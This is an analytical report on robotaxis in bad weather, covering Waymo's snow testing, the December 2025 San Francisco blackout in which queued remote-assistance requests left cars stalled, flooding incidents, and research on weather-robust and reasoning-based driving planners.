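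Waymo's newer vehicle, the Ojai, carries 13 cameras, five lidars and six radars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles* (2026). The older Jaguars have 29 cameras. Having fewer cameras doesn't necessarily make a car drive worse in snow, because cameras that all lose contrast at the same distance can't compensate for one another.

Waymo tested its cars in several snowy cities during the winter of 2025–26. *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* (Fish, 2026) reports that Denver's winter was warm and dry, and that people still sat in the driver's seat there. Waymo said that the whole fleet benefits from what one vehicle learns, including in Minneapolis snowstorms. This is plausible for cars with the same sensors and software, but only driving in Denver's own snow can confirm it. *Waymo is tweaking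 its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (Hunt, 2026) describes efforts to choose better drop-off points when a snowbank blocks the kerb. In the meantime, a passenger could tap a button to make the car pull further ahead.

Waymo began offering public driverless rides in Denver on 1 September 2026 (Blyn, 2026, *Driverless Waymo taxis now available for booking in Denver*). In late November, the Los Angeles Times reported that the company was still testing its vehicles in snow and winter conditions, so the launch does not yet show that Waymo can carry the public through snow without a driver. In Detroit, the company has begun tests with nobody at the wheel, but only employees will be able to ride at first (Arizona Daily Star, 2026, *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities*).

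KUNC's *Waymo has arrived in Denver* (2026) cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, based on Waymo's data, which found that Waymo's cars had fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers in a handful of cities. That is good evidence about ordinary driving in those cities, but whiteouts would hardly affect the average. Scott Moura, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told KUNC that it remained to be seen whether the cars would be safer in Denver's bad weather.

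### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's automated cars could detect that the lights were dark, and were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. But many of the cars stopped and blocked the road.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to cross at dark traffic signals. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it first deployed the cars, and they worked in smaller power cuts. During a larger one, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the requests backed up. Cars waiting for an answer stayed where they were and added to the congestion.

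Waymo (2026) told the state regulator in a filing that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these, the car eventually continued by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total doesn't show how many cars stalled at dark lights.

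*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another stopped a fire engine on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The agency believes its records leave out many incidents because staff were dealing with the emergency instead of writing reports.

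Waymo's account and the city's differ on when the trouble began. Waymo says its cars had no notable problems with dark signals in the first hours. The city's records show that firefighters arriving at the substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and that dispatchers started calling the hotline at about 3 p.m. Both could be true if the early trouble had little to do with dark signals. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a public hearing on the power cut, SFCTA (2026), reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That figure appears to count stops rather than cars, since only 829 cars were in the area and some stopped more than once.

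The backlog is the best-supported explanation, but much of the evidence comes from Waymo. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, which could have cut cars off from their remote helpers. Smith raised the same possibility and suggested that Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives would not say how many remote staff it had per car or how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

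Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction is useful, but the requests for help resulted from engineers' decision about when the cars would ask for it.

### When every car uses the same fallback

One car waiting for confirmation does little harm, but when hundreds wait at once, a small rise in demand can cause long delays. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If 35 arrive each minute, most cars wait only briefly. If 50 arrive, the queue grows by ten a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and the next to ask will wait seven and a half minutes. Stopped cars also block others. In pictures from the power cut, Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis,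 and he points out that staff may have to free particular cars before the rest can move.

Stopping therefore becomes more harmful as more cars do it, so each car should require less confidence to keep driving. In the earlier example of the lay-by and the motorway, raising the penalty for stopping from 2 to 30 lowered the required confidence from 97% to 69%. A car that treats its own stop as harmless will stop too readily when hundreds of others are also stopping.

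After the December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo changed its system so that it can mark a region as having a blackout. Cars in that region don't need to request confirmation at dark traffic lights, Waymo's Chinmay Jain told city leaders (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

Knowing about the blackout makes the car's reports of dark signals more trustworthy, as a snow forecast did for the detector described earlier. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the car's software reports a dark signal for 99% of lights that are out and for 0.1% of working lights, perhaps because of glare. If 1 light in 1,000 is out on an ordinary day, only about half of these reports are correct, so it is sensible for the car to ask a person to confirm them. In a blackout that has turned off half the lights, about 99.9% are correct. The car then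 no longer needs a person to confirm that the light is dark, even though the camera image is the same, but it must still judge whether the junction is clear.

Waymo also added an alert for sudden surges in requests, so the company can learn of a problem from the first cars that have it, before the rest run into it. This would be useful in a snowstorm too.

These changes were mainly for blackouts, and flooding caused similar trouble in November 2026. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that Waymo cars blocked traffic at two flooded places in San Francisco before the company suspended its service. In May, Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after a car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. It updated the software, but a car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026).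 The cars in San Antonio and Atlanta were not cautious enough, while at least some of those that stalled in San Francisco may have been too cautious. Adjusting a single threshold for entering water reduces one kind of mistake but allows more of the other, unless the car also gets better at judging depth. In 2015, Sivak and Schoettle had used a photograph of a flooded road as an example of a scene that computers would find hard to recognise.

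Less than a week later, before the next storm, the company talked to the mayor's office and paused its service. It had become better at abstaining, though its cars still had trouble with floods.

A whiteout would also affect many cars at once, and stopping in the road during one would be more dangerous than stopping at a city junction. A safer plan would give each car a nearby place to park and keep enough of those places free for the whole fleet.

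### Unfamiliar appearance and unfamiliar roads

If an automated car drives badly in snow, the cause may be the look of the scene or the layout of the road. Tests that use footage from a snowy city can't distinguish the two, because the streets differ as well as the weather. To test appearance alone, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Constant Eye*, used an image-generating model to produce ten new versions of each of 2,304 real driving scenes, including heavy snow, heavy rain, dusk and motion blur. The road and the other vehicles stayed almost exactly where they were.

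They then tested three planners, which are networks that choose a path from camera images, and scored each path out of 100 based on collisions, staying on the road, progress, comfort and other measures. They compared three versions of each planner. One had ordinary training, one also trained on some of the altered styles (a form of domain randomisation), and one used DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model trained on a vast number of images. They kept DINOv3 frozen, so training on driving data could not change it. The table shows how far each score fell on styles that none of the planners had trained on.

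| Planner | Ordinary training | Training with altered styles | Frozen DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 10.1% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| DiffusionDrive | 7.9% | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| GTRS-Dense | 5.8% | 3.1% | 0.7% |

With a smaller version of DINOv3, the score fell by 2.2% when the vision model was frozen and by 7.5% when training could adjust it, though both versions did about equally well on the original images. Wang and colleagues suggest that the adjustable version came to rely on textures specific to the driving data, which would make it another case of a network learning a shortcut.

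These results show that some failures in bad weather happen because the car misinterprets information it has, and that broader visual training can prevent many of them. They don't show that the planners could handle a whiteout, because the altered images leave the road visible. No vision model can recover a truck that has disappeared from the image. Wang and colleagues leave unfamiliar road layouts to future work.

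The test also treats the human driver's path in the original scene as correct for every version of it. In real snow, a good driver would slow down because the road is slippery. A planner that did so in the test could lose points for making less progress, while one that drove as if the road were dry could get nearly full marks. The test therefore measures whether a planner ignores changes in appearance, which is desirable at dusk but only partly so in snow.

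### Models that reason before they act

Pratt doubted that better recognition would be enough. In an interview that appears to date from about 2020, he told Ross that deep learning was "really high-performance pattern matching". A driver who sees a mother holding a child's hand at a red light expects them to wait, but may be less sure about two teenagers with skateboards. Pratt argued that people can make this judgement without seeing thousands of examples, because they understand what it is to be a parent or a teenager. Engineers could train a network on such cases only if they already knew that the cases mattered.

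Ed Olson, head of the driverless-car company May Mobility, makes a similar argument in Tech Brew. He compares gathering every rare event to collecting Pokémon, and says it doesn't work because new situations keep appearing. A 16-year-old with a new licence has seen very little, but can reason about an unfamiliar scene.

Several companies are trying to give cars this ability with models that write out their reasoning and choose a path. If a ball rolls into the road, such a model might write that a child could follow, then plan to slow down. Nvidia announced Alpamayo, a set of driving models, simulation tools and data, in January 2026. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, told Tech Brew that models of this kind give a vehicle more reasoning and flexibility. That is a reason to expect better driving in rare situations, but it is not a measurement of it.

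Motional, another driverless-car company, has released data for training such models. *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* (Kannan, 2026) describes 20,000 clips of unusual events, totalling 105 hours chosen from 10,000 hours of driving. The clips have 247,000 annotations describing where things are, why a particular action is right, and what might have happened if the car had acted differently. The last kind could be especially useful for a whiteout, where the driver has to compare stopping with moving slowly.

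The clips include bad weather, but they come from Pittsburgh, Las Vegas, Los Angeles and Singapore, and only Pittsburgh regularly has snow. Kannan, a vice president at Motional, says the data will enable better planning scores but gives no figures. Some may come from a public challenge that uses the data, with winners due in December 2026.

Training on written reasons could also reproduce Pratt's problem. A model may learn what a good explanation looks like without learning to act on it. The models trained on letter strings, described earlier, sometimes reached the right answer after writing the wrong steps, so a sensible explanation is weak evidence of how a model chose its action. A car's network could write "slowing because the road is icy" while choosing its speed directly from the camera image.

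Researchers can test whether a car's written reasoning affects its driving by changing the text while keeping the images the same. If the new text says the road is dry and the planned speed doesn't change, the text probably wasn't controlling the speed. If the speed does change, the text has some influence, but the car is then vulnerable to mistakes in it, so a useful model would also need to check the text against its sensors. A second test would compare the same model with and without written reasoning on events absent from its training. Better driving with the reasoning would show that it helped, even if the text didn't fully explain the model's decision.

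Reasoning also takes time. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, identify an unresolved conflict between the slow reasoning of language models and the need to control a vehicle within milliseconds. A fast controller could slow the car while a slower model works out where to stop, much as the drone described earlier kept its landing places within reach.

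Simulators can supply some of the rare events that both kinds of test need. Tech Brew reports that companies generate plausible scenes with dangerous weather or broken traffic equipment, partly because so little real footage is useful. Motional's chief executive, Laura Major, said that less than 1% of its driving data is useful. Engineers can simulate the same whiteout with and without a truck behind the car, and check whether the car's decision changes when it should. But the simulation can't show that real snow would hide the truck in the same way, or that the tyres would grip as the engineers assumed. A simulator that tests one car at a time would also have missed the problem in San Francisco, which arose because hundreds of cars requested help at once.
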